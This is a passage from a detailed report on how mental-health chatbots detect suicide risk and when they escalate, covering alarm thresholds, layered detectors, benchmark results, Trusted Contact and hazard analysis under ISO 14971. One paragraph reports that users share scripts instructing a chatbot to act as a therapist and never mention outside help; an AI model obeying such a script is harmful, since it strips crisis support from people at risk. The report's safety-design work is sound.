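| Middle | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| Loose | 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 2.9% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 225 more conversations, with about 40 extra false alarms for each. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches only 60 more, with about 666 extra false alarms for each. Whether the loose setting is worth using depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

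Let *p* be the estimated probability that a conversation contains risk, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of speaking up:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever *p* is above about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. The average conversation in the example has a probability of 0.15%, so the system should raise an alarm even when it has no information about the conversation. A developer who insists that no number of false alarms could outweigh one missed case is in effect arguing for showing everybody a crisis message. People would soon stop reading the message, and it would no longer prevent harm.

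*F* depends on what the alarm sets off, so different responses can have different thresholds. *F* is small if a person or a second program only takes a closer look, as with Clare R's filter. If the alarm sends a message to the user's mother, a false one may damage the user's trust and violate their privacy, so the threshold should be higher. *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems* (Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues, 2019) describes Help4Mood, a program for people with depression that had two such thresholds. At the lower one it offered a list of options, from taking a bath to phoning a suicide helpline, and at the higher one a human caregiver stepped in.

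### Detection designs

The simplest detector is a list of words and phrases. It is fast, and anyone can see why it raised an alarm. But it will flag a student who nearly "died of embarrassment" and miss a man who writes that he has found someone to take his dog "for afterwards".

Questionnaires replace free text with fixed questions and a cut-off score. After interviewing eight experts, Tielman and colleagues drew up a protocol that uses questionnaires to decide whether a possible risk is serious enough to refer the person to human care. They recommend setting the cut-off with clinical specialists and adjusting it if the system detects too many or too few cases. Where no suitable questionnaire exists, their default is to refer someone whose problem meets at least two of three criteria: it has lasted a long time, it is severe, or it is getting worse. They expect developers to adapt this rule,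 since suicide risk calls for referral sooner than poor sleep does.

A questionnaire can miss suicidal thoughts if it relies too heavily on its opening question. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, researchers asked 1,570 people whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, then asked about specific thoughts. Of the 332 who answered no, 11 reported having thought "I should kill myself" and another 35 "maybe I should kill myself". A program that stopped after a "no" to the first question would have missed all 46.

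Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Many of them turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings, and learn which embeddings tend to go with risk. This lets them detect risk in wordings that no keyword list contains, and they need little enough computing power to run on every message. But they learn little about situations that are rare in the examples, and the most dangerous situations are usually the rarest.

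The language model that writes the replies can also judge the risk. It already has the conversation and, unlike a classifier, can ask a question when the signs are unclear. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such models can help with psychological assessment but can't yet replace validated tests or clinical judgement when the stakes are high, partly because small changes in a prompt can change their answers. Relying on the chatbot alone is also risky because, if a user leads it to treat the whole conversation as fiction, both its replies and its judgement of risk may be wrong.

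### How Ash combines several detectors

Some products use several kinds of detector because each kind has its own weaknesses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash does this. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

1. Ash's own language model, which Slingshot trained on anonymised psychotherapy data and on experts' annotations, looks for risk as it talks and gives crisis resources in its replies.
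2. A separate embedding model scans everything the user writes. Slingshot trained it on real usage and tuned it for high sensitivity, so it also flags many messages that turn out to be harmless.
3. A slower language model, the verifier, checks the flagged messages and is tuned to reject false alarms.
4. If the verifier confirms suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and direct routes to human support.
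5. The system then monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns, or until the session ends if that comes sooner.

The embedding model and the verifier have no access to Ash's replies or internal state, so the chatbot's mistakes can't affect their results. As a result, a banner can appear while Ash continues an ordinary conversation, for example when someone mentions a suicide attempt from years ago.

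Suppose that a verifier checks the 11,410 alarms the embedding model raised in the earlier example, and confirms 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones. The app would then show about 1,354 justified banners and 1,000 unjustified ones, so 58% would be right instead of 12.5%. But because the verifier only checks alarms, it can't catch cases that the embedding model missed. It would also discard 5% of the correct alarms, which would raise the number of missed cases from 75 to 146.

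Ash itself could still recognise that those 146 people are in danger. If it caught 90% of them, about 15 would remain. This assumes that the chatbot and the classifier fail independently, which is optimistic because both may well miss a vague hint. Encouragingly, Insel reports that Slingshot's own audit found that Ash had responded appropriately in nearly all the risky conversations the classifier missed.

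The five-turn limit on extra monitoring is harder to judge. It keeps one remark from changing the rest of a long conversation. But a person who mentions suicide, gets an awkward reply and changes the subject may not bring it up again until much later. By then, the monitoring will have ended unless a new message has triggered the classifier again.

### Two benchmarks for detection

To measure how well language models recognise risk, researchers need conversations or posts with trustworthy labels. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of labelled Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals labelled 600 posts for testing and 420 for development. The labels cover suicidal ideation, self-harm and several kinds of abuse and assault, and record whether each problem is past or ongoing. Suicidal ideation is labelled active only if the post mentions intent, a method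 or preparation. Thoughts of suicide without any of these are labelled passive, although they are active by the usual definition.

Of the 54 test posts that contained ongoing active ideation, Claude Sonnet 4 missed two, Gemini 2.5 Pro three and GPT-5 five. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, missed 24. Newer models have since replaced all of these. A miss in this count is not always dangerous, because a model that labels active ideation as passive has still detected suicidal ideation. In one post, a homeless 18-year-old wrote of being at the end of their life but didn't know whether they would "do it". The clinicians labelled this passive, while GPT-5 labelled it active. The difference matters much more if only active ideation triggers a call to a relative than if both labels trigger the same banner.

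We can also use the published scores to calculate how GPT-5 would perform as a yes-or-no detector for all the kinds of crisis together. It missed about 11 of the 414 posts that contained a crisis, which is a sensitivity of about 97%. It wrongly flagged about 23 of the 186 posts that contained none, which is a specificity of about 88%. At that specificity, a million ordinary conversations would produce more than 120,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be far lower, because even the posts without a crisis came from forums about subjects such as depression, loneliness and abuse, and few ordinary conversations resemble them.

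Combining models improved overall accuracy but not detection of the category that matters most, ongoing active ideation. In Byun and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the three commercial models matched the clinicians' labels exactly for 84.5% of posts, against 82.2% for Claude, the best single model. But the vote caught 94.4% of posts with ongoing active ideation, slightly fewer than Claude caught alone. Further training made the open models' labels more precise, but the two largest models' average sensitivity across the categories fell by three to five percentage points.

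The test labels may slightly favour GPT-5 and Claude. A psychologist re-examined 131 of the 600 test posts because those two models had disagreed with the original labels. This is a sensible way to find human mistakes, but it misses any mistakes that the models also made.

In *MHDash*, Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) tested systems on whole conversations. They used GPT-4o to turn social media posts labelled by psychology experts into 1,000 dialogues, each with ten messages from a distressed user and ten replies. They then tested six large language models and two smaller classifiers on 150 of the dialogues.

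The two classifiers, which the team had trained on other dialogues from the same set, had the best overall accuracy, identifying the type of concern correctly 75% and 77% of the time, compared with 31 to 45% for the language models. But the classifiers missed every severe case and every suicide attempt. More than half of the dialogues had nothing to do with suicide, so a classifier could score well by getting the common categories right. GPT-4o and three other language models caught all the severe cases, but most of the language models missed half of the attempts. They also missed 43.5 to 78.3% of the moderate-risk cases.

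Some of these figures rest on very few conversations. Only 23 of the 1,000 dialogues concerned a suicide attempt, so the test set held about four, and "half" means roughly two. The moderate-risk result rests on a larger sample of just over 20 dialogues. Some of those misses may be harmless, since rating a moderate case as severe would also count as a miss. GPT-4o may also have weakened signs of risk when it turned posts into dialogues, and the models tested were already old when the paper appeared.

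### Why systems miss risk

People often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, or in the middle of a conversation about something else. A long message about debt might mention only once that the family will be fine when the insurance pays out. Stamatis and colleagues point out that researchers who write test prompts may not reproduce this indirect, colloquial language, so a detector can do well on their prompts but badly with real users. Slang, emoji and deliberate misspellings also vary between groups and change quickly, so a year-old word list or classifier may miss current terms. False alarms are common too, because people often joke about dying.

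Some people attribute their own thoughts to a friend or a fictional character. Under the CRADLE Bench guidelines, clinicians were to label only what the poster had experienced, so a post about a friend's self-harm did not count. That makes sense for Reddit, but a detector trained on such labels might miss a chatbot user who describes their own risk as a friend's.

Detectors also confuse past with present risk. In CRADLE Bench, the three commercial models caught 93 to 97% of ongoing self-harm but only 70 to 77% of past self-harm. They also produced false reports of past self-harm. One person wrote at length about a fear of taking pills and mentioned having once been afraid of harming themselves. GPT-5 and Claude both labelled this as past self-harm, but the clinicians saw no crisis in it. A chatbot shouldn't ignore a past suicide attempt, because it raises a person's risk. But if the chatbot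 treats every mention as an emergency, someone who has recovered can't talk about what happened without triggering a crisis response.

Other signs appear only across several messages. A man might say on Monday that he isn't sleeping, on Wednesday that he has given away his guitar, and on Friday that he feels calm at last. A classifier that scores one message at a time would flag none of them. To catch the pattern, the system needs a record that lasts between sessions, which some users will not want the company to keep. Zhang and colleagues argue that models do worse when risk emerges gradually, but they published no single-message results for comparison, and each of their dialogues is a single session.

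There is little evidence about detection in languages other than English. CRADLE Bench uses posts from English-language forums. Byun and colleagues mention a benchmark of Chinese hotline transcripts, and Li and colleagues list the lack of testing across cultures among the main unsolved problems. A company that has measured its detector's sensitivity in English can't assume the same figure for Polish or Tagalog, because speakers may use different idioms and may be more or less willing to speak openly about suicide.

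A safety filter can also prevent detection. Gemini returned no labels for 14 of the 600 CRADLE posts because its filter blocked them as prohibited content. If a company used such a model as its detector, some of the most disturbing messages might never get a risk rating. The system should treat a blocked message as a possible sign of danger and pass it to another detector, not record it as a message without risk.

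### Asking as a means of detection

When the signs are unclear, a chatbot can ask directly about suicide. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used a language model to judge from people's written answers how much support they needed. Without a direct question about suicide, the model tended to miss suicidal thoughts in particular, and adding one significantly improved its assessments. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the psychotherapists whose ratings were the standard for comparison rated each person's need for support immediately after assessing suicidality.

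In 2019, Tielman and colleagues recommended that a system ask about suicidal thoughts only after something in the conversation suggests a risk. They wrote that a suicide line can ask immediately because the call itself is a sign of risk, but a general first-aid line should wait. Their reason was suicide contagion, the finding that hearing about a suicide can prompt vulnerable people to attempt it.

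Asking people about suicide does not seem to make them more suicidal. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies and found very slightly less suicidal ideation after people had been asked (a standardised difference of −0.13). The odds of suicidal behaviour were also lower, at 0.71 times those of the comparison. Another meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), covered 13 articles and found no significant harm. The result seems to hold for children and for frequent questions. Repeated screening did not increase suicidal thoughts in 8- to 12-year-olds, according to National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* reports no worsening among patients who answered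 repeated surveys over four weeks, although a few of them gave negative feedback.

The contagion argument also relies on people learning that someone has died by suicide, which gives them an example to follow. A question gives them an opening to talk instead. Still, the participants in these studies had mostly agreed to take part in research run by people, and a chatbot's question might affect someone differently. Even if asking is harmless, it may not help. *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?* (Smith, 2023) summarises a review in which suicide screening did not reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts. The review also raised the possibility of more attempts, on very limited evidence. Screening programmes include whatever happens after the question, so that result may reflect the follow-up more than the question itself.

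The evidence therefore removes the main reason for waiting until the danger is obvious. That doesn't mean a chatbot should ask everyone. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet would find the question strange, and someone who is asked every time they mention a bad day may stop mentioning them. A low threshold for asking and a higher one for alerting anyone else would fit the research and allow for the harm a false alarm can do. The editorial *How to Ask About Suicide?* notes that more than a dozen papers found no harm in asking, but that research has not yet established how to ask.

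When a chatbot asks a user about suicide, a "no" should lower the estimated risk but not erase the signs that prompted the question. Suppose that the chatbot asked in all 1,425 conversations that the detector had correctly flagged, and cancelled the alarm whenever the user said no. If half of these users denied their suicidal thoughts, as people did in the studies that Obegi reviewed, the system would lose about 712 correct alarms and its sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 48%. The real loss could be smaller, because people who have already hinted at suicidal thoughts may be more willing to admit them.

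A person may also tell a program something that they later deny to a human. In one study in Obegi's review, nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. A chatbot's alarm may therefore have been right even if the person tells the clinician who follows up that nothing is wrong.

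## What should happen once danger is recognised, and when should a person take over?

Recognising risk helps someone only if the system responds usefully. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) describes designing a chatbot with seven psychologists and ten people who had recovered from eating disorders. One psychologist asked early on, "what does the chatbot do if there is risk?" Possible answers range from asking another question to sending an ambulance.

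### The ladder of responses

Six responses form a rough ladder. The higher steps involve more people, leave the user less control, and depend on more things that the chatbot's developer doesn't run.

| Response | What happens | What must work |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and explore | The chatbot keeps talking and asks about intent, plan, means, history and protective factors | The chatbot asks plainly and uses the answers, and the user answers honestly |
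| Safety plan | The user writes down how to get through a crisis and whom to contact | The user is calm enough to write it, can find it later and can reach the people on it |
| Referral | The chatbot offers a crisis line or another service | The number is live, serves the user's country and is open at that hour, and the user is willing to call |
| Alert | The system tells a friend, relative or clinician | The user has consented, the contact details are current, and the contact sees the message in time |
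| Handover | A trained person takes over the conversation | Somebody is on duty and can see what the user has already written |
| Emergency services | An ambulance or the police go to the user | Somebody knows where the user is, and a crew is free to go |

A system can take several of these steps at once. In an interview by the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside suggests that a chatbot could offer to help someone in an acute crisis through the next ten minutes, connect them with 988, and share ways to lower their stress while they are on the line. Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit and has had suicidal thoughts herself, wants the chatbot to judge urgency first, because someone who plans to act today needs a different reply from someone whose thoughts come and go.

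Suppose a woman has thought about killing herself every night this week. If she has no plan or wish to act, the chatbot can keep talking with her, help her write a safety plan and offer a crisis line in case the thoughts get worse. If she says she will act tonight, the chatbot should leave the safety plan for later, immediately try to connect her with a person and keep talking with her until someone answers.

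A referral requires the least work from a developer because it leaves most of the work to the user, who has to decide to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again. Whiteside compares an acute suicidal state to tunnel vision, in which people find it hard to solve problems or remember how they coped before. Being connected directly is easier for them than having to call a number. She wants chatbot companies to help fund services such as 988 so that staff are available to take these handovers.

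Researchers have mostly recommended that AI help practitioners rather than serve as a crisis resource, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with recent mental health concerns, including suicidal ideation. Many people nevertheless use general-purpose chatbots when acutely distressed. Even if a developer tells users that its product isn't a crisis service, it still has to decide what the product does when someone uses it as one.

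### When to refer, and how

Tielman and colleagues turned these decisions into explicit protocols in 2019, before chatbots ran on large language models. By default, the program should refer a user to a person when a problem meets two of three criteria (long-lasting, severe or worsening). A man who has slept slightly badly for a year can stay with the program, but it should refer him if his sleep is also getting worse. The rule fits suicide badly, because someone who became suicidal this afternoon and has felt equally suicidal since meets only the criterion of severity.

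What happens next depends on whether the system knows who the user is. If it does, it can refer the user automatically:

1. Before the user starts, the system explains that it may contact a caregiver, and the user agrees.
2. If a caregiver can join at once, the program announces this and the caregiver takes over the conversation.
3. If nobody can join and the user is in crisis, the program contacts the caregiver, tells the user that it has done so, and says when to expect a reply. It also gives the user the caregiver's contact details, in case the user can get through sooner or the network fails, and suggests ways to reduce the danger in the meantime.
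4. If there is no immediate crisis, the program asks the user to contact the caregiver and informs the caregiver too. The caregiver gets in touch only if the user hasn't done so within a set time.

An estimate of the waiting time matters because a person who hears nothing may think the caregiver has forgotten them. Tielman and colleagues left open whether some dangers are so severe that a system should contact someone without consent.

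Sharp and colleagues designed a chatbot that follows a similar pattern. It is for adults waiting for eating disorder treatment, so each user already has a doctor. When it detects a serious medical or psychiatric risk, it can end the session, tell the user to go to the nearest emergency department and alert the doctor. The participants who had recovered from eating disorders wanted the chatbot to explain at the start that it might alert someone. They and the psychologists approved of the final design, but the designers' presence may have inhibited criticism. Ending the session could also cut someone off at the worst moment, a risk Ni and Yang described, and the doctor may not read the alert that day.

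Automatic referral is impossible if the user is anonymous, so the program can only encourage them to seek help themselves. Tielman and colleagues call this self-referral, and they based their protocol for it on the theory that pushing an idea someone finds unacceptable can make them resist it more. The program chooses among three strategies:

- It *facilitates* when the user is willing to see a person, by simply giving contact details.
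- It *persuades* when the user is doubtful and the problem is at least moderate, or when the user is unwilling but the problem is severe. It then gives the contact details unless the user objects.
- It *accepts* the refusal in the remaining cases, but leaves the contact details in case the user has a change of heart.

To test these strategies, the researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them a dollar each. Each of the 160 participants in the analysis imagined three situations in which they had trouble sleeping. The situations varied in how bad the problem was and how large an obstacle stood between the participant and a therapist. For about 80% of participants, the obstacle was money, which they had named as their main reason for not seeking help. After each situation, they chatted with an animated agent that used one of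 the three strategies, then rated how likely they were to seek help, how likely they were to use the agent again, and how well it had listened.

Persuasion increased the intention to seek help more than either of the other strategies when the protocol called for it. Willing participants intended to seek help when the agent only gave them contact details. Contrary to the prediction, unwilling participants felt better heard when the agent tried to persuade them than when it accepted their refusal, and the strategy made no difference to whether they would come back.

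The experiment provides little evidence about suicidal users. About 60% of the participants had scores that indicated at least moderate insomnia, so many of them knew the problem they were imagining, but nobody was in danger and nobody had to make a call. An agent can also partly argue away the obstacles in the experiment, such as the price of a clinic. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Jennifer Lockman explains that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. A cheaper clinic doesn't address that belief. Tielman and colleagues warn that real reluctance may be harder to overcome, and they didn't test their protocols for detection and automatic referral.

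### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, resembles automatic referral, but with a friend in place of the caregiver. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult with a personal account can name one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. The user must supply the contact's email address and can add a phone number. Business and university workspaces don't have the feature.

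When an automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT's notice to the user also suggests ways to start talking to the contact. OpenAI's trained reviewers read the conversation only after the user receives this notice. If they approve a message to the contact, it says only that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to get in touch.

The notice to the user lets them call the friend first and explain in their own words. It also warns a user who doesn't want anyone to intervene. Users can remove their contact at any time.

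Leaving the chat out of the message protects the user's privacy, but it means the contact can't tell whether the user mentioned a passing thought or a plan for tonight. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* therefore advises the friend to ask plainly about suicide, then about whether the person is thinking of acting soon, and to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. In effect, an untrained person has to explore the risk again. The user may be less open this time, just as many people in Obegi's review were less open on the telephone. OpenAI tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, but a friend who missed the message for a night might still feel responsible.

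OpenAI's one-hour review target doesn't include the time it takes the friend to read the message and reach the user. The company states that the feature is not an emergency service.

OpenAI has reported almost nothing about the feature's results. In September 2026 a spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people have named a contact, how often the reviewers send a message, or whether contacts respond. The NPR reporter and her editor both used ChatGPT and had never received a prompt to set up the feature. A colleague who created a new account wasn't offered it either. When she asked about it in a voice conversation, where the feature doesn't yet work, ChatGPT first suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

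OpenAI says that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal. That is late, because the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People who live with suicidal thoughts said in focus groups held by Whiteside's nonprofit that they wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But those people already attended peer support groups. Lockman doubts that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to choose a contact.

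An outside group has tested the older alerts to parents. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) comes from an institute whose funders include philanthropies and makers of some of the products it evaluates. The testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the parents' accounts linked to these new accounts received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered necessary.

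Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the test produced two alerts in total, and that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its process for linking accounts. These figures don't give a detection rate, because one alert can cover many prompts. The result from the new accounts is more troubling. If alerts depend on a long history, as Common Sense Media suspects, they will produce fewer false alarms but miss a teenager whose first mention of suicide is also the most urgent.

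### How a staffed clinic does it

MindSpot, an Australian government-funded clinic that assesses and treats anxiety and depression remotely, shows how escalation works when therapists are on duty. Nielssen, Dear and colleagues (2015), most of whom worked at the clinic, report its results for the year to June 2014 in *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals*. Although MindSpot isn't a chatbot, it has a similar problem because most patients come directly from the public and the staff may be thousands of kilometres away.

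Patients begin with an online questionnaire. Anyone who reports thoughts that life isn't worth living, or a plan or intention to end it, immediately sees details of crisis and emergency services. A therapist then phones as soon as possible and, with support from a senior colleague, asks a fixed set of questions about thoughts, past attempts, means and timing. Patients who asked for contact by email only still get this call, because the terms of use warned them about it.

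Most patients then write a safety plan that names at least three people or services they agree to contact if they get worse. If a patient can't guarantee their own safety for at least 24 hours, or the therapist has another reason to think the danger is imminent, MindSpot refers them to a local crisis team or emergency services.

Of the 9,061 people in the audit, 2,366 (26%) reported suicidal thoughts and 213 (2.4%) a plan or intention. MindSpot urgently referred 51. It asked police to check on three of them, and an ambulance went to a fourth, who said she had already harmed herself. The other 47 agreed to an urgent referral. Staff confirmed that a local service had received each of these 47 referrals and, for most, also confirmed that the service had contacted the patient.

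An urgent referral took about three hours of a therapist's time, which came to roughly 150 hours in a year for MindSpot. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 24% of them needed an urgent referral, the same share as among MindSpot's 213 patients, the referrals would take about 860,000 hours a week, or the full working time of more than 21,000 people. The two groups differ, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Still, the amount of work involved may help explain why OpenAI sends an alert to a friend instead of offering a clinician.

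MindSpot's staff worked from eight in the morning to eight in the evening, Monday to Saturday, but people use chatbots at all hours. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that trial participants used Therabot more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A service that promises to hand chatbot users over to a person therefore needs staff on duty at night too, or an agreement with a crisis line that is open all night.

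### How trials keep watch

Trials of generative chatbots usually add human supervision that an ordinary user wouldn't have. Crisis Now reports that Therabot's users could keep talking to it during a crisis, and it would try to help them through. Staff were also watching, and they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal ideation, and corrected unsuitable replies, such as medical advice, 13 times (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). These interventions were rare, since users sent an average of 260 messages each, but a version without staff would have left all 28 problems to the chatbot.

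Staff in other studies had less to respond to. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided, using preset criteria, that nobody needed a call. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could watch the exchanges, and the program was to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up, but no alert occurred. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) combined OpenAI's moderation tools with a daily manual review, which flagged nobody. Its participants were doing a stress exercise, and the researchers hadn't asked about suicide. A daily review could also come almost a day after someone disclosed a danger.

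A pilot may produce no alerts because no one was at risk or because the detector missed those who were. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety for up to a year, and clinicians confirmed that the automated safeguards had escalated cases appropriately. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Checking escalated cases can reveal false alarms, but clinicians would also have to read unflagged conversations to find missed cases.

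Short trials can also miss what happens afterwards. *Safety and User Experience*, a trial that compared a generative version of Woebot with a scripted one in 160 adults, lasted two weeks and had no follow-up. The researchers wouldn't have known if an awkward crisis response had led someone to stop seeking help a month later.

### Escalating too readily or too late

A response that is too strong can frighten or humiliate someone who was not in immediate danger. Police may arrive, a hospital may hold the person against their will, or a parent may learn something the person had chosen not to share. Whiteside says that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear judgement or losing control over their choices. Obegi's review gives similar reasons. Whiteside and other suicide prevention experts have asked chatbot companies to avoid "carceral responses", meaning ones that rely on police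 or confinement.

If MindSpot had automatically called emergency services for everybody who reported a plan or intention, it would have sent police or an ambulance to 213 people. Its therapists spoke to patients first, and the clinic sent emergency services to four. Nielssen and colleagues knew of no suicides among the people MindSpot assessed, but they couldn't establish the outcome of every urgent referral, so the audit can't prove that all the others were safe. They also knew of several hospital admissions, but they don't report whether any were involuntary or how the police visits went. Such responses could plausibly do harm, but the audit didn't measure it.

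The same reasoning applies to messages sent to relatives. If a detector like the one in the earlier example triggered them automatically, most would be mistaken. A human reviewer can prevent many of these mistakes, but review adds delay and means that a stranger reads the conversation.

Users who dislike referrals also find ways around them. Whiteside reports that suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot to act as a therapist and never mention professionals or outside help. A chatbot that follows such a script no longer offers any step of escalation, low or high. She suggests that the chatbot instead decline the role, explain that it is a machine and help the user think of someone to talk to.

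A user may die if a chatbot escalates too late or not at all. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to an older version of ChatGPT, but not to her parents, best friend or therapist. Trusted Contact didn't exist at the time, and it could have alerted someone only if she had enrolled. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her, or whether the prospect of one would have kept her from telling even ChatGPT.

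Timing matters because many crises pass. Whiteside says that people at the height of a crisis often don't realise that their feelings may ease within days or even hours. An alert that reaches a friend the next morning may therefore come too late. A response that gets someone through those hours can help even if no clinician arrives.

A referral also helps only if the person acts on it. The best evidence comes from MindSpot, where patients agreed to 47 of 51 urgent referrals. But these patients had sought treatment and were talking to a therapist, who then arranged their care, so the result is better evidence for handovers than for crisis banners that only display a phone number. The crowdworkers in Tielman and colleagues' experiment only stated what they would do.

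The ladder's thresholds should therefore start low, so that even a weak sign prompts a question. Confirmed suicidal thoughts justify a safety plan and the offer of a crisis line, while the conversation continues. An alert or a handover makes sense when the user can't say that they will stay safe for the next day, which is MindSpot's test. Users should be told beforehand that an alert or handover might happen. Emergency services are for a user who has already acted on suicidal thoughts, or who is about to and can't be reached in time by anyone else.

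The 24-hour test depends on an honest answer, so MindSpot also lets therapists refer patients whose assurances they don't believe. A therapist on the telephone can hear a flat voice or a long pause and can ask a supervisor, while a chatbot in a text conversation has only the user's words. If those words conflict, for instance if a user mentions saying goodbye to friends but insists that everything is fine, a person should take over.

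## Which failures should a specification name, and how should each be written as a requirement?

A developer can't build a sensible rule like "Hand over to a person when the user's words conflict" until somebody decides what counts as a conflict and how soon the person must take over. Makers of medical devices make such decisions through hazard analysis. They start from the injuries a product could cause and work out how each could happen.

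### Hazard analysis, step by step

The main international standard is ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It covers software, and ISO says makers of products that aren't medical devices can use the same process. So a company could follow it even if the FDA doesn't review its wellness chatbot.

The standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation exposes people to one. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk control lowers the risk, and residual risk is what remains.

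People who apply these definitions often disagree about what the hazard is. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* gives the example of a software bug that makes a program display the wrong medication. The bug, the display and the medication are all potential sources of harm. One solution is to reserve the word "hazard" for the last link before the hazardous situation and to treat earlier links as causes. For a chatbot, a sequence of events might look like this:

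1. Developers train a classifier mostly on explicit statements about suicide (the cause).
2. A man writes at length about debt and adds that his family will be fine when the insurance pays out. The classifier doesn't react, and the chatbot replies with budgeting advice alone (the hazard).
3. The man has hinted at suicide, and nobody has asked him about it (the hazardous situation).
4. He hurts himself, or decides that nobody will notice and stops looking for help (the harm).

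Engineers often split the probability of harm into two factors:

*P*(harm) = *P*(hazardous situation) × *P*(harm, given that situation)

A test can estimate the first factor by counting how often the chatbot ignores such hints. Nobody yet knows the second. A specification should therefore limit how often the hazardous situation occurs rather than wait for evidence of deaths. Some researchers leave out probability. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* rates only the severity of a bad reply, on a five-point scale, so a fatal error that happens daily ranks no higher than one that happens once in ten years.

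*Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* lists six stages in the process: risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk control, a judgement on the overall residual risk, a report, and the collection of information during and after production. The manufacturer decides how to carry them out. ISO requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not say what level is acceptable, so two chatbot makers could both follow the standard while accepting very different numbers of missed cases.

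The standard also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* gives two examples: people use a chatbot as a crisis resource instead of contacting a professional, and they assume it has clinical authority. A notice that the product is "not for emergencies" doesn't remove either hazard. Manufacturers must also consider risks that their own controls create. Clare R, one of the chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, sent users to crisis services when it detected a safety concern, but also blocked them from using the app further. Blocking users could cause the kind of rejection Ni and Yang describe.

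Engineers have several ways of finding hazards. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* connects many of them with the growth of aviation and nuclear power. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a harm and work backwards to its causes. In failure mode and effects analysis, they take each part of a system and work out how it could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study, they apply words such as "no", "late" or "other than" to every step. For a referral, these words suggest that the chatbot might offer no crisis line, a reviewer might not read the case until the next morning, or the phone number might be for the wrong country.

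### Why a language model makes this harder

At a public meeting in November 2025, the FDA used the standard ISO 14971 to illustrate how makers of AI mental health devices might manage risk, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025). But the standard's process is easier to apply to a product whose maker can list everything it does, such as a scripted chatbot. For a language model, the analysis has to cover kinds of reply rather than individual replies, and testers have to send the same message many times to see how much the replies vary. Advisers to the FDA recommended in 2024 that makers of generative devices report how repeatable the outputs are and how frequent and severe the errors are.

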